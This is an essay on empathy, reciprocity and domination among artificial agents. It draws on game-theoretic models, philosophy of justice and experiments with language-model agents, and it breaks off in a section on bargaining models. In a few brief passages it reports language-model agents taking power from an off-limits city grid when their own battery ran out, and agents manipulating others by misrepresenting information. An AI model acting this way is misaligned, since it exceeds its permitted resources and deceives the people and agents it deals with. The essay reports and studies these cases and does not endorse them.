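# Would a society of artificial agents need empathy, and what would keep its weaker members from being dominated?

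## What empathy, need and domination mean among artificial agents

An artificial agent is a program that chooses its own actions to reach a goal. In a language-model agent, a large language model chooses the actions, keeps some memory of past events and uses software tools. Such agents now bargain with one another, divide up work and share money or computing time, all from unequal positions. Whether the stronger agents would come to look after the weaker, and what would protect the weaker if they did not, are partly questions for computer science, but most of the terms used to discuss them come from psychology and political philosophy.

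In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) put five language-model agents into a simulated economy for 30 days. Each agent starts with a store of energy and uses some for every token (a word or piece of a word) it writes. The energy used per token rises with the square root of the model's size, so writing 1,000 tokens uses about 45 units for the largest model and 30 for each of the three smallest. A correct answer to an exam question adds 200, 500 or 800 units, depending on the question's difficulty. An agent whose store reaches zero switches off, and only a donation from another agent can switch it back on.

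Suppose one agent has plenty of energy and its neighbour will run out in a day. The researchers told agents either to maximise their own energy or to maximise the group's total, which makes the five stores something like a shared budget. Agents given the group goal began donating energy to revive others, and sometimes gave so much that they switched themselves off.

That gift raises three separate questions. The first is whether the group works better when its members care for each other. It does not always. The larger models in this economy spent more energy than they earned, even after the researchers dropped the surcharge for size, so giving energy to one of them tends to reduce the total that the donors set out to raise, unless its advice to the others makes up the difference. The second is whether care would arise because it is useful. *The Energy Society* cannot settle this, because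 changing one sentence in the instructions brought on the donations. The third is whether help would reach an agent that can give nothing back. Agents that help only because they expect a return could treat helping a neighbour that will soon earn again as an investment, but they have a reason to leave it switched off if it will never earn again.

### Reading another's state, being moved by it, and caring

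Cognitive empathy means working out what state another agent is in, without being moved by it. Affective empathy means that the other's state changes one's own state or motivation, so that its distress is also bad for oneself. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) built both into a very simple program. One agent, the Possessor, controls the food. The other, the Partner, cannot act. Each is either well fed or hungry, and a well-fed agent goes hungry with probability 0.1 at every step. The Possessor can eat the food or pass it to the Partner. It learns from rewards for lowering its drive, a quantity that is about 0.05 when it is well fed and 3.0 when it is hungry.

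For cognitive empathy, the researchers let the Possessor observe whether the Partner was hungry. For affective empathy, they changed what the Possessor was trying to lower:

$$D = D_{\text{possessor}} + w\,D_{\text{partner}}, \qquad w = 0.5$$

The Possessor now counts the Partner's hunger half as much as its own. Observing the Partner's state without this coupling made almost no difference, and the Possessor rarely passed the food. An agent that counts only its own hunger always does better to eat, because each step spent passing food risks a step of going hungry. With coupling, the Possessor kept both agents fed, but it passed food far too often unless it could also observe the Partner's state. With both, it passed food mainly when the Partner needed it. In a later version, where both agents could move and feed each other, observation without coupling still failed to produce help. The researchers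 set the weight $w$ by hand, so the result shows what coupling does but not where it might come from.

Information about another agent's need is as useful to an agent that wants to profit from it as to one that wants to help. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which a Supplier agent bargains with a Purchaser agent, with the Supplier given different amounts of information. In one condition, the Supplier gets a vague hint that the Purchaser is in a hurry. In another, it also sees the most that the Purchaser can pay. A helpful Supplier could use that knowledge to offer a quick sale at a price the Purchaser can afford, while a greedy one could use it to charge the maximum. Exploitation appeared when the gap in knowledge was large.

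Manipulative people seem to differ from others more in lacking shared feeling than in having any special skill at understanding people. *Cold hearts and dark minds* (Shukla and Upadhyay, 2025) pooled 14 studies covering 5,328 people and looked at Machiavellianism, a personality trait marked by manipulation and deceit. People who scored higher on this trait tended to have slightly lower cognitive empathy, the ability to understand others' feelings (a correlation of −0.09), and clearly lower affective empathy, the tendency to share those feelings (−0.29). The results varied a good deal between studies, and they concern people rather than artificial agents.

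Affective empathy is not the same as care. Psychologists separate empathic concern, which is directed at the other person, from personal distress, which is directed at oneself. *Combining Virtual Reality and Biofeedback to Foster Empathic Abilities in Humans* warns that strong shared distress can end in self-centred responses. For example, a person may leave the room instead of helping. An artificial agent that infers its partner's hunger from outward signs could, in principle, escape the shared distress in the same way, by no longer looking. Compassion differs from empathy by including a motive to act, according to *Empathy AI in healthcare*, which draws on a review of 43 definitions.

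Care, as used from here on, also requires a lasting disposition to help another for the other's sake, even when the other cannot repay. The coupled Possessor comes close, since it feeds a Partner that will never do anything for it. It is hard to say whether it does so for the Partner's sake or to lower its own drive, because the equation makes these the same thing.

None of these definitions requires consciousness. They concern what an agent keeps track of, what counts as a harm to it, and what it keeps doing when helping brings it no benefit. In *From the Physics of Society to a Sociology of Artificial Agents*, Bülbül (2026) recommends the same restraint as a research method. If one agent writes "I trust you" to another, a researcher can study what follows between them without assuming that the words mean what they would mean to a person.

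### Inequality, exploitation and domination

A weaker agent can fare badly in several ways, which call for different remedies. The mildest is inequality, where one side ends up with less. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents running on the company's Claude models traded the real belongings of 69 employees. In two of the four parallel markets, each person's agent was randomly assigned to run on either Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model, or Haiku 4.5, its smallest. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Across items that each model sold once, Opus got $3.64 more on average; the median price in the market was $12. The people with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice. They rated their deals as fair as everyone else did, and of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11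 preferred the results of their Haiku market. These results don't show that the Opus agents recognised a weaker opponent and deliberately exploited it.

Exploitation means taking a disproportionate gain from another party by using its weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Exploitation* (2001) recounts an example from John Locke in which a merchant charges the captain of a ship in distress 5,000 pounds for an anchor that normally sells for 100, knowing that the captain will have to pay. The captain may well be better off with the anchor than without it, but Locke still thought the price unjust. Detecting exploitation therefore requires asking what the price would have been without the distress, not just whether the weaker party benefited. An agent that revived a switched-off neighbour in return for all the neighbour's later earnings would be in the merchant's position.

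An agent is dominated when another has the power to interfere with it at will, even if the other never uses that power or offers it a bad deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Domination* (2018) treats slavery as perhaps the clearest case and also discusses employers who can fire workers at will. Such an employer may never fire anyone, but his workers may still do whatever he tells them. Hansen and colleagues ran a variant of their economy with a cheap sabotage action, which agents rarely chose. If only one agent had been able to use it, that agent would have dominated the others even if the 30 days had passed without sabotage.

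This theory may count a devoted nurse as dominating her patient, because she has the power to harm the patient. Some feminist philosophers object that a theory with that result must be mistaken. One reply is that penalties for abuse mean she cannot harm the patient at will. Either way, evidence that the stronger party is kind is not evidence that the weaker party is secure.

"Weaker" also covers several conditions. An agent can have less capability, like Haiku in the Claude market, or less information, like a Purchaser whose budget the Supplier can see. It can be short of resources, like an agent near zero energy. Or it can lack authority, as in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), which gives language-model agents unequal power over a common resource in a closed simulation. Its case studies include agents that manipulated others by misrepresenting information. These conditions do not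 always go together, and a more capable agent can be shorter of resources. In the competitive version of *The Energy Society*, the three small models stayed active for all 30 days in every run, while the larger ones spent more than they gained.

When a stronger agent dominates a weaker one, the person the weaker agent acts for is often worse off. That person may not notice the loss, as the example of the $38 bike seller shows. The system as a whole may also suffer. In the Supplier and Purchaser experiment, moderate gaps in information could lead to market failure, which serves neither side.

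The remaining candidate is the agent itself, whose status is disputed. Republican political philosophers such as Philip Pettit and Frank Lovett hold that only a being able to act intentionally on its beliefs and desires can suffer domination. Those who define beliefs and desires as whatever internal states track the world and steer action can argue that some language-model agents already qualify. Those who think interests require felt experience will answer that no one has shown that these agents have it. Bülbül thinks it is a scientific mistake to assume that an agent's cooperative behaviour involves human intention or experience, and Hansen and colleagues use the word "survival" only as an analogy. The dispute matters most for an agent that can give nothing back. It is hard to say what anyone would owe such an agent if it has no interests and acts for nobody, but if it acts for a person,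 that person's claim remains whichever side is right.

### Three kinds of artificial society

The evidence comes from agents with very different origins. Some begin with no knowledge of people and learn by reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning experiments, such as Yoshida and Man's, several agents train together and each adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. Researchers control every condition and the agents cannot be copying human behaviour, so these studies best show which conditions are enough to produce helping or taking. The results can depend on details that seem minor. In *Tapes Together Strong* (2026), a related study in which small programs evolve by selection, stealing spread widely under one way of accounting for energy and sharing took over under another, when the amount transferred was fixed. Such agents are also far simpler than any now in use, so the findings may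 not carry over.

Language-model agents in a simulation are closer to current practice. They have been trained on an enormous amount of human writing about fairness, generosity and revenge, which makes their behaviour richer and harder to interpret. When such an agent gives energy away, it may be responding to the incentives, following its instructions or continuing a familiar kind of story. Experimenters can learn what alters the behaviour by changing one condition at a time, as Hansen and colleagues did, but they cannot learn this way whether care has arisen among agents that started without it.

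These simulated groups may also be too small or too uniform to count as societies. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, say a society needs four properties: members with their own objectives, shared rules, real autonomy, and a large population that keeps interacting over time. They argue that no existing system fully has all four. One simulation with 10,000 agents was large enough, but its agents had cooperative objectives and its designers set the rules.

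Finally, deployed agents act in settings where real people gain and lose. Studying them can show that a harm happens outside the laboratory and whom it affects, but seldom why it happens, because nobody has held the other conditions constant. *Project Deal* is unusual because it assigned its models at random, but it was a pilot among volunteers from one company, and Anthropic did not make the market especially competitive.

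### Three games and four views

Much of the argument about cooperation uses a few simple games. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents each choose to share or to grab. If both share, each gets 3 points, and if both grab, each gets 1. If one grabs while the other shares, the grabber gets 5 and the sharer gets nothing. Grabbing earns more points whatever the other agent does, so two agents who each reason correctly end up with 1 point apiece when they could have had 3. If they expect to meet again, the reasoning changes, because an agent that grabs now may lose the other's cooperation later.

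Chicken takes its name from two drivers who race towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. Swapping the two lowest payoffs in the same numbers produces this game. An agent that yields to a grabber now gets 1, while two grabbers collide and get nothing, so the best reply to a grabber is to yield. An agent that could survive a collision can risk grabbing repeatedly, but a fragile one cannot, so unequal players may settle into a pattern in which the same one always yields.

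A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by taking more, but all lose if all do so. The prisoner's dilemma is one example, and sharing a resource extends the problem to a group. In *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025), four language-model agents draw power from one battery. An agent that takes an extra unit keeps all of it and bears only a quarter of the loss. With 22 units left, one agent reasoned that they should coordinate and make the battery last. Once it was empty, all four moved in the same turn to a city power grid that was off limits to them. They had shared the battery fairly among themselves, but their next move harmed others.

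All three games give every player a move that matters to the others. A very weak agent may have none. Yoshida and Man's Partner can neither share nor grab nor retaliate, so the Possessor has nothing to hope or fear from it, and this is the situation on which the main views of the subject divide:

- Care can grow out of repeated dealings, because agents that meet again, or hear how others have behaved, do well to help.
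- Unequal dealings produce a dominance hierarchy, a stable ranking in which the lower members regularly yield to the higher.
- Care has to be built into the agents, as evolution built it into some animals, because usefulness alone will not extend it to those who cannot repay.
- Rules and divided power protect the weak better than feeling does, a view with roots in republican political thought, because protection that rests on the goodwill of the strong lasts only as long as the goodwill.

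## The view that care can grow out of repeated dealings

The case for this view starts with agents that care only about themselves but expect to keep meeting. The biologist Robert Trivers argued in *The evolution of reciprocal altruism* (1971) that natural selection can then favour help between unrelated animals, even when giving it puts the helper at a disadvantage. In his model, selection works against cheaters, which accept help and give none back. He applied the model to fish that clean parasites off other fish, to the warning cries of birds, and to people.

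Flycatchers, small birds that mob owls near their nests, seem to help neighbours that have helped them. Krams and colleagues tested 32 pairs, each with two sets of neighbours facing an owl. Only one set had helped the pair earlier. Stevens and Duque (2016) report that 30 pairs went to the neighbours that had helped them, two stayed at their own nests, and none went to the other neighbours.

A flycatcher can cooperate with its neighbours over repeated dealings without being fond of them. The view also claims, more boldly, that an agent with a lasting inclination to help, or a lasting dislike of having done harm, can do better than one that recalculates its advantage at every meeting. If so, something like empathy could benefit the agents that have it.

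### How much future cooperation needs

Robert Axelrod, a political scientist, and William Hamilton, a biologist, asked in *The evolution of cooperation* (1981) when reciprocal help can hold out against agents that take help without returning it. The answer depends on the chance, $w$, that two agents will meet again. The payoffs here are the same as before (5, 3, 1 and 0).

Suppose an agent's partner will share until the agent grabs, and will grab at every meeting after that. An agent that always shares gets 3 now, 3 more with probability $w$, 3 more with probability $w^2$ and so on, which adds up to $3/(1-w)$. An agent that grabs gets 5 now and 1 at each later meeting. Sharing is at least as good when

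$$\frac{3}{1-w} \ge 5 + \frac{w}{1-w} \quad\Rightarrow\quad w \ge \frac{5-3}{5-1} = 0.5$$

The numerator, 2, is what an agent gains today by grabbing. The denominator, 4, is how much its payoff drops afterwards, from 5 to 1. If the chance of meeting again is at least one half, a selfish agent has no reason to grab from this partner.

When a partner forgives, the chance of meeting again, $w$, must be higher for sharing to be the better choice. Tit for tat, the strategy that won Axelrod's computer tournament, shares at the first meeting and then copies whatever the other agent did last. An agent can grab once, share at the next meeting while tit for tat grabs back, and return to mutual sharing at the third. This earns the agent 5 and then 0 over the first two meetings, whereas steady sharing would earn 3 each time. Steady sharing therefore does at least as well only if $3 + 3w \ge 5$, which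 means $w \ge 2/3$.

Sharing also has to get started among agents that all grab, where a lone sharer loses out. If $w = 0.9$, two players meet ten times on average. Two tit-for-tat players then expect 30 points each, two constant grabbers expect 10 each, and a tit-for-tat player paired with a constant grabber expects 9. A few newcomers playing tit for tat will outscore the grabbers around them if at least 5% of their dealings are with one another, because they score 20 points more with a fellow sharer than grabbers score with each other, and only one point less with a grabber.

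Looking back on this work, Axelrod (1992) wrote in *Citation Classic Commentary* that reciprocity can be stable "provided the shadow of the future is long enough". The partner must also be able to retaliate, and the view that unequal dealings produce hierarchy starts from cases where it cannot.

### Reputation among strangers

Software agents may deal with a stranger only once, which puts $w$ close to zero. Helping can still benefit an agent through indirect reciprocity, in which someone other than the partner it helped learns of the help and returns it. *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity* (2021) describes this as one of the few mechanisms that can produce cooperation without repeated meetings or kinship. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, take the term from Alexander and credit Nowak and Sigmund with an evolutionary model of it.

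Such models mostly use the donation game, which researchers have since also played with language models. A donor can pay a cost $c$ to give a recipient a larger benefit $b$. Suppose that everyone helps unless they know that the recipient refuses to help others, and let $q$ be the chance that a donor knows the recipient's reputation. An agent that gives once and receives once ends up with $b - c$. A refuser saves the cost, but it gets help only from donors who haven't heard about it, so it averages $b(1-q)$. Helping pays better when

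$$b - c > b(1-q) \quad\Rightarrow\quad q > \frac{c}{b}$$

If helping takes 1 unit from the donor and gives the recipient 5, donors need to know the reputations of more than one partner in five. Agents that keep and share honest logs could easily meet that condition.

Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak (2015), in *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions*, compare "honest" strategies, which cooperate in public and in private, with "hypocritical" ones, which cooperate in public but try to get away with defection (refusing to cooperate) where few are watching. A self-interested agent that knows the simple condition above has reason to become hypocritical whenever the chance that others will learn of its defection falls below $c/b$.

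### Why a disposition can beat calculation

Calculation also fails to sustain cooperation when agents know which meeting will be their last. If two agents know that their tenth meeting is the last, neither has a reason to share at it. Nothing they do at the ninth can then change what happens at the tenth, so they have no reason to share at the ninth either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier meeting.

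In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank imagined two people who want to open a restaurant together, one a good cook and the other a good manager. Each could cheat the other without being caught, so two purely calculating people would never go into business. Frank's solution was that somebody who would feel too guilty to cheat makes a much better partner, provided that others can recognise the trait. He thought they often can, because people find it hard to fake a blush or a tone of voice. People who feel this guilt give up some chances to cheat, but they can join ventures that calculating people can't. Frank did not expect everyone to become honest, because in a wholly honest population nobody would bother to check partners, and cheats would do well.

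In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that penalizes itself more than 2 points for grabbing will share with a sharer even at their last meeting, because grabbing would be worth less than the 3 points it gets by sharing. But it will also share with a grabber, because grabbing would earn it 1 point minus the penalty, which is less than the 0 it gets by sharing. The agent then gets 0 at every meeting while its partner gets 5. If guilt doesn't depend on what the partner does, it protects others from the agent but leaves the agent open to exploitation.

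### Guilt in simulated populations

*Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023; journal version July 2025) tested whether guilt could survive that weakness. Its agents are far simpler than language models. Each pair plays ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent that cooperates loses $c = 1$ point and gives its partner $b = 2$ or $b = 4$ points. Guilt is a penalty of $\gamma$ points that an agent imposes on itself after defecting.

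The researchers gave the agents six strategies. One always cooperates and another always defects, and neither involves guilt. Agents using the other four start by defecting and take a guilt penalty for it. Some then switch to cooperation, while others keep defecting and taking the penalty. These four strategies also differ in whether the guilt is "social". An agent with social guilt takes no penalty when its partner has defected and shows no guilt, but it loses a further $\gamma_s$ to find out about the partner. An agent with non-social guilt takes the penalty whatever its partner does, but doesn't lose $\gamma_s$.

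Agents copy one another's strategies, and the higher another agent's score, the more likely they are to copy it. In one version, 100 agents all deal with one another. In another, 900 agents sit on a grid and deal only with their four neighbours. The last version uses networks of 1,000 agents in which a few hubs have many links and most agents have few.

The strategy that matters most here has social guilt and switches to cooperation; call it repentant. To compare two strategies, the researchers asked which more easily takes over a population of the other. The repentant strategy has the edge over constant defection when

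$$\gamma + 11\gamma_s < 9(b-c)$$

The right-hand side is what two repentant agents earn by cooperating for nine rounds after a bad start. The left-hand side is the points an agent loses by feeling guilty once and by checking its partner eleven times, once when the partner also repents and ten times when it never does. With $b = 2$ and no points lost to checking, guilt can take away up to 9 points.

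The penalty that comes with guilt can also be too small. The repentant strategy beats agents with social guilt that keep defecting only if $\gamma + \gamma_s$ exceeds $c$, the payoff an agent gives up by cooperating. Below that, an agent does better to defect and take the penalty every round, much as a company may treat fines as a cost of doing business.

When every agent deals with every other, guilt works well only in a narrow range of conditions. Repentance was most common when checking reduced an agent's payoff only slightly and guilt reduced it about as much as cooperating did. When guilt reduced it more, agents that always cooperated, and so never lost payoff to guilt, did better than repentant ones, and constant defectors then exploited these cooperators. Non-social guilt failed altogether in this setting. It also did harm, because agents that skipped the checks outscored repentant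 ones and were then easily exploited by defectors.

Guilt was much more robust when agents had fixed neighbours. On the grid, with $b = 2$ and checks costing 0 or 0.1, repentant agents dominated the population across guilt costs from about 1 to 8. With $b = 4$, plain cooperators often dominated instead, because cooperators in clusters protect one another and need guilt less. On the networks with hubs, even non-social guilt became fairly common at $b = 4$, because the agents that had it were protected by being among others that felt guilt.

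These results support part of Frank's argument, that an emotion that penalizes the agent who feels it can be stable among agents that copy whatever scores well. As Science News' *Can AI 'feel' guilt?* points out, they show whether guilt survives and spreads once some agents have it, but not how it could first arise. Sarita Rosenstock, a philosopher who has used game theory to study the evolution of guilt, raised a further problem there. A present-day chatbot can apologize without any penalty, and an agent with bad aims could feign remorse and then offend again. In the simulations, guilt carries a real penalty that partners can detect. Deployed agents would need some equivalent, such as a payment that others can verify.

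### How disagreement ruins reputations, and how perspective-taking repairs them

A repentant agent has to read only its current partner, but reputation works only if many observers reach roughly the same verdict. Without a central record they often won't, because they have seen different acts or misread the same one. *Evolution of empathetic moral evaluation* (Radzvilavicius, Stewart and Plotkin, 2019) models the effects of this disagreement in the donation game. Some agents always help, some never do, and "discriminators" help only recipients they think well of. Observers update their opinion of each donor by a shared norm. Under one such norm, Stern Judging, a donor earns a good reputation by helping good recipients and refusing bad ones, and a bad reputation otherwise.

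*A mathematical look at empathy* (Masuda and Santos, 2019) explains the difficulty with three people. Alice thinks Bob is bad, so she refuses to help him, as the norm requires. Chloe, who is watching, thinks Bob is good, so she marks Alice as bad for turning him away. If Chloe later refuses to help Alice, anyone who still thinks well of Alice will mark Chloe as bad. The disagreement about Bob has then led to disagreements about Alice and Chloe, even though everyone has followed the norm.

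Small errors are enough to make this process ruinous. Suppose a population consists entirely of discriminators, 2% of intended acts of help fail, and observers get 2% of their verdicts wrong. Under the equations of Radzvilavicius and colleagues, each discriminator ends up in good standing with only half of the others. A newcomer that never helped anyone would also be in good standing with half of them. Its reputation would be unrelated to its conduct, so it would receive as much help as everyone else, give none, and spread.

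Perspective-taking stops the process when Chloe judges Alice. Chloe now asks whether Alice did the right thing given what Alice believed about Bob. Alice refused Bob because she thought he was bad, so Chloe marks her as good and goes on helping her. They still disagree about Bob, but the disagreement doesn't spread. If all observers judge this way, then under the same equations a discriminator is in good standing with about 96% of the others and a constant refuser with about 6%.

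The researchers use "empathy" to mean that an observer judges from the donor's point of view, and they write $E$ for the probability of this. In the terms used here, this is purely cognitive empathy. In simulations with 100 agents, raising $E$ could increase the average rate of cooperation from near zero to near one.

They then let $E$ spread by imitation, starting with a population of discriminators. An observer that takes the donor's view tends to think well of more agents, so it helps more often and gives up more of its own payoff. Where most agents are in good standing with most observers, this extra help earns approval, which brings help in return. Where opinions are close to random, the extra help earns very little approval. The outcome can therefore depend on how much perspective-taking there is at the start, and it also depends on the norm. Under all four norms in the model, helping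 a recipient in good standing earns approval and refusing one earns disapproval, but the norms differ on how to judge an agent's treatment of recipients in bad standing.

| Norm | Refusing a bad recipient | Helping a bad recipient | What happens to perspective-taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | Good | Bad | Settles at a high level if it starts above a threshold, otherwise falls to zero |
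| Shunning | Bad | Bad | Becomes universal if it starts above a threshold, otherwise falls to zero |
| Simple Standing | Good | Good | Can rise at first, then wears away to zero |
| Scoring | Bad | Good | Has no effect, because the recipient's reputation doesn't count |

If the recipient gains five times what the helper gives up, and error rates are the same 2%, the researchers' formulas give a threshold of about 0.27 for Stern Judging and 0.19 for Shunning. Under Stern Judging, a population that starts above the threshold reaches an $E$ of about 0.73. Under both norms, a population that starts below the threshold ends with nobody helping. So self-interested agents can come to judge one another from the other's point of view, but only if some of them already do.

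Masuda and Santos ask how Chloe is supposed to know what Alice thinks of Bob, and what she should do if she knows more about Bob than Alice does. Both questions matter more for agents that can lie. In the model, observers read the donor's opinion correctly, but a language-model agent could keep its money and falsely claim to have thought badly of the recipient. A shared public record would avoid this problem. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* (2021) observes that communities have long built institutions that broadcast reputations. Radzvilavicius and colleagues note that complete perspective-taking is mathematically equivalent to having everyone agree on reputations, so a trusted record could have the same effect without empathy.

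### Partners with nothing to return

None of these models produces care for those who can't give anything in return. In each, the partner has something worth having, because it can share or grab at the next meeting, or it can help somebody else and build a reputation that others want to reward. An agent that gives up $c$ to help a partner that can never help it, punish it or affect its reputation gets nothing back, however large $w$ or $q$ is. It will score lower than a neighbour that doesn't help, and where agents copy success, the habit of helping such partners will tend to die out.

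Indirect reciprocity comes closest to closing the gap, because a third party returns the favour instead of the recipient. But the recipient needs a good reputation, and in these models agents earn one largely by giving, so an agent with nothing to give looks like one that refuses. In the energy economy of Hansen and colleagues, an agent down to its last units that declined to donate to a neighbour in good standing would get a bad reputation under all four norms. Chloe's perspective-taking would not prevent this, because she considers what a donor believes about the recipient but not whether the donor has enough to give. And when she excuses Alice for refusing Bob, Bob still goes without help, even if Alice was wrong about him.

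A community could adopt a norm under which refusing to help a helpless agent ruins the refuser's reputation. Self-interested agents would then have a reason to help, but only when others might notice, and those observers would need their own reason to uphold the norm.

Defenders of the view can reply that a disposition may spread because it benefits those who have it and still amount to real concern for others. De Waal (2008) complains that discussions of altruism often fail to separate a behaviour's function from its motive, and natural selection acts only on the behaviour's effects. Rosas similarly holds that reciprocal help is not altruism in the biological sense, because it benefits the helper in the long run, but that this leaves open whether the helper's motives are altruistic. An agent with sincere concern might well help partners that can't return the help, because it doesn't check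 whether they can.

How long such generosity could last depends on how hard it is to check whether a partner can return help. If a fraction $r$ of partners never can, an agent that helps everyone wastes $rc$ per meeting on average. An agent that checks first uses $k$ instead, so helping everyone is the better policy only while $rc < k$. People often can't tell whether a stranger will one day be useful to them, which keeps $k$ high. For an artificial agent that can look up its partner's energy store or spending limit, $k$ is close to zero, so selective help is the better policy even if only a few partners can never return it.

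## The view that unequal dealings produce hierarchy

Moral philosophers have long discussed partners that can give nothing in return. In *Of Justice*, a section of his second *Enquiry* (1751), David Hume imagined a species living among people that could reason but was too weak in body and mind to resist them or "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thought people would be bound by humanity to treat these creatures gently but would owe them no justice, and that the creatures could have no rights or property against their masters.

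Hume believed that rules of justice exist only because they are useful, and tested this by imagining situations in which they have no use. Nobody divides up the air, because there is plenty for everyone. After a shipwreck, people seize whatever will save them, and few would call it a crime. Restraint towards creatures that can't resist would be useless in the same way, since their masters would lose nothing by taking what they liked. Annette Baier's *Hume on Resentment* (1980) points out that this adds a third condition to the two in Hume's earlier *Treatise*, moderate scarcity and moderate selfishness. The new condition is a limit on inequality in the power to make others feel one's resentment, so an intelligent agent without that power falls outside justice.

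The creatures would hold their possessions only with their masters' permission, and only kindness would restrain those masters. In the terms used here, the creatures would be completely dominated even if nobody ever harmed them. Hume's examples suggest that kindness is a weak restraint. He wrote that Europeans imagined they held this position over the people he called Indians, and threw off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". He also wrote that men in many nations had reduced women to something like slavery. He thought men everywhere had the combined strength to keep this up, but that women could usually break up the men's alliance and win a share of the rights.

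The view that unequal dealings produce hierarchy requires only the passage's claim about what the strong will do, not its claim about what they owe. It holds that agents pursuing their own advantage will restrain themselves towards partners that can hurt or help them, and that all other agents will depend on the goodwill of the strong.

### A contract that leaves out the dependent

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that moral principles are principles of rational choice. In his account, purely self-interested agents would agree to limit what they do to one another, and each could expect to do better by keeping to the agreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, Gauthier's bargainers know their own talents and possessions. In John Rawls's rival theory, a "veil of ignorance" hides such facts from the people choosing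 the principles.

This knowledge affects the terms. Suppose two agents can produce 6 points together and divide them as they like. Alone, the strong one would make 2.8 and the weak one 1. The strong agent could ask for at most 5, because the weak one would refuse anything below 1, and the weak agent could ask for at most 3.2. Under Gauthier's rule, they compare the fraction of its possible gain over working alone that each gives up, and choose the division that makes the larger fraction as small as possible. Here each gives up half, so the strong agent gets 3.9 and the weak one 2.1. If both could make only 1 alone, the same rule would give them 3 each.

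Gauthier, adapting an idea of Locke's, does bar agents from bargaining with any advantage they gained by making others worse off. If the strong agent made its 2.8 by raiding the weak one, it would have to give up that advantage before bargaining began, but it could keep the 2.8 if it made it with a faster processor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that unequal natural abilities could therefore bring dominance back even after the bargainers had set aside every past injustice.

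The weak agent in this example still gets something, because the pair produces more together than apart. In *Beyond the Social Contract*, Martha Nussbaum (2003) asks about people for whom this isn't true. She describes Sesha, a woman in her late twenties with cerebral palsy and severe cognitive disabilities. Sesha loves music and hugs her parents, but she will never walk, talk or read, and she needs others to wash, dress and feed her. People bargaining for mutual advantage would have no reason to include somebody whose care requires more than she could ever produce. Gauthier accepted this, and Nussbaum quotes him as saying that people who lower a society's average well-being are "not party to the moral relationships grounded by a contractarian theory". Nussbaum thinks any such theory has failed as an account of justice, for people like Sesha and for those who do the unpaid work of caring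 for them.

Her main target is Rawls, whose theory she considers the strongest of its kind. His veil of ignorance hides people's wealth, class and sex from them, but they still know that their abilities fall within the normal range. Rawls put off the question of care for everyone outside that range until after the choice of basic institutions. Cynthia Stark's *Contractarianism and cooperation* describes a similar tension in Rawls, who seems to base claims to justice on personhood but also endorses Hume's condition that justice applies only among people of roughly equal ability.

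Nussbaum accepts that disabled people contribute in many ways when society makes it possible. She doesn't think this is enough to defend the theory, because some people will always need more than they can give back.

Another answer is for someone else to bargain on the weaker member's behalf. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Andrew Cohen, Bob will make an agreement with Jane only if she also accepts duties towards his dog, Rosko. The person a weak software agent acts for could protect it in the same way. Julia Tanner objects, in the case of animals, that such protection depends on what the bargainers happen to care about. An agent whose owner has little bargaining power, or doesn't notice its losses, would get little protection.

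Nussbaum's objection concerns what justice requires. It doesn't show that self-interested agents would behave any better than Gauthier's theory implies, so a defender of the hierarchy view can accept everything she says about Sesha and still expect artificial agents to exclude those who are dependent.

### What the strong lose when the weak stop cooperating

The repeated prisoner's dilemma gives a more exact version of Hume's condition. Keep the strong agent's payoffs at 5 for taking and 3 for sharing, but let it earn $p$, instead of 1, at each meeting after the weak agent stops cooperating. With $w$ again the chance of another meeting, sharing is at least as good as taking when

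$$\frac{3}{1-w} \ge 5 + \frac{wp}{1-w} \quad\Rightarrow\quad w \ge \frac{2}{5-p}$$

| What the strong agent still earns ($p$) | Chance of meeting again that it needs | Average number of meetings at that chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 2.8 | 0.91 | 11 |
| 3 or more | No chance is enough | None |

The only change in the game is that the strong agent has less to lose. It gains as much from sharing as before and is no greedier. As its position improves, the requirement rises slowly at first and then very steeply, so a small improvement can end cooperation that had looked secure. Hume's creatures are the case where $p$ is 5, because their masters can keep taking everything whether or not the creatures cooperate.

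A weak agent can sometimes keep the peace by accepting a smaller share. For the strong agent to prefer sharing, its share must be at least

$$5(1-w) + wp$$

With $p = 2.8$ and an even chance of meeting again, that comes to 3.9 of the 6 points, which leaves the weak agent 2.1. These happen to be the shares Gauthier's rule gave. The weak agent would get only 1 point alone, so it has reason to accept, and cooperation continues. But it now gets the smaller share every time. Whether this counts as exploitation depends on why $p$ is high, much as Locke's judgement about the anchor depended on the captain's distress.

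$p$ may be high because a strong agent does well alone, can take by force, or has other partners waiting. The weak can do something about the last of these. If a strong agent can leave each partner it has robbed and find another that will share with it, it earns at least 3 at later meetings, and no single partner's refusal will restrain it. But if all its possible partners hear about the robbery and refuse together, $p$ can fall back to 1. Ten weak agents that share information may therefore be safer than one moderately strong agent that doesn't know what happened to the others.

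The strong can also combine to dominate the weak. Carole Pateman and Charles Mills, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, argue that men and white people, respectively, have in effect made contracts among themselves to dominate everyone else. On their account, the stronger group dominates partly through cooperation among its members. If so, fair treatment among powerful agents would be little evidence of how they treat outsiders.

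### Unfair shares without malice

Unequal treatment can also arise between groups that are equally able and bear each other no ill will. Robert Axtell, Joshua Epstein and Peyton Young showed this in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (2001). Two agents divide 100 points, and each demands 30, 50 or 70. Both get what they demanded if the total is no more than 100, and otherwise both get nothing. Agents remember what recent partners demanded and usually make the demand that would do best against those. Each agent also carries a visible tag, such as a colour, that is unrelated to its abilities.

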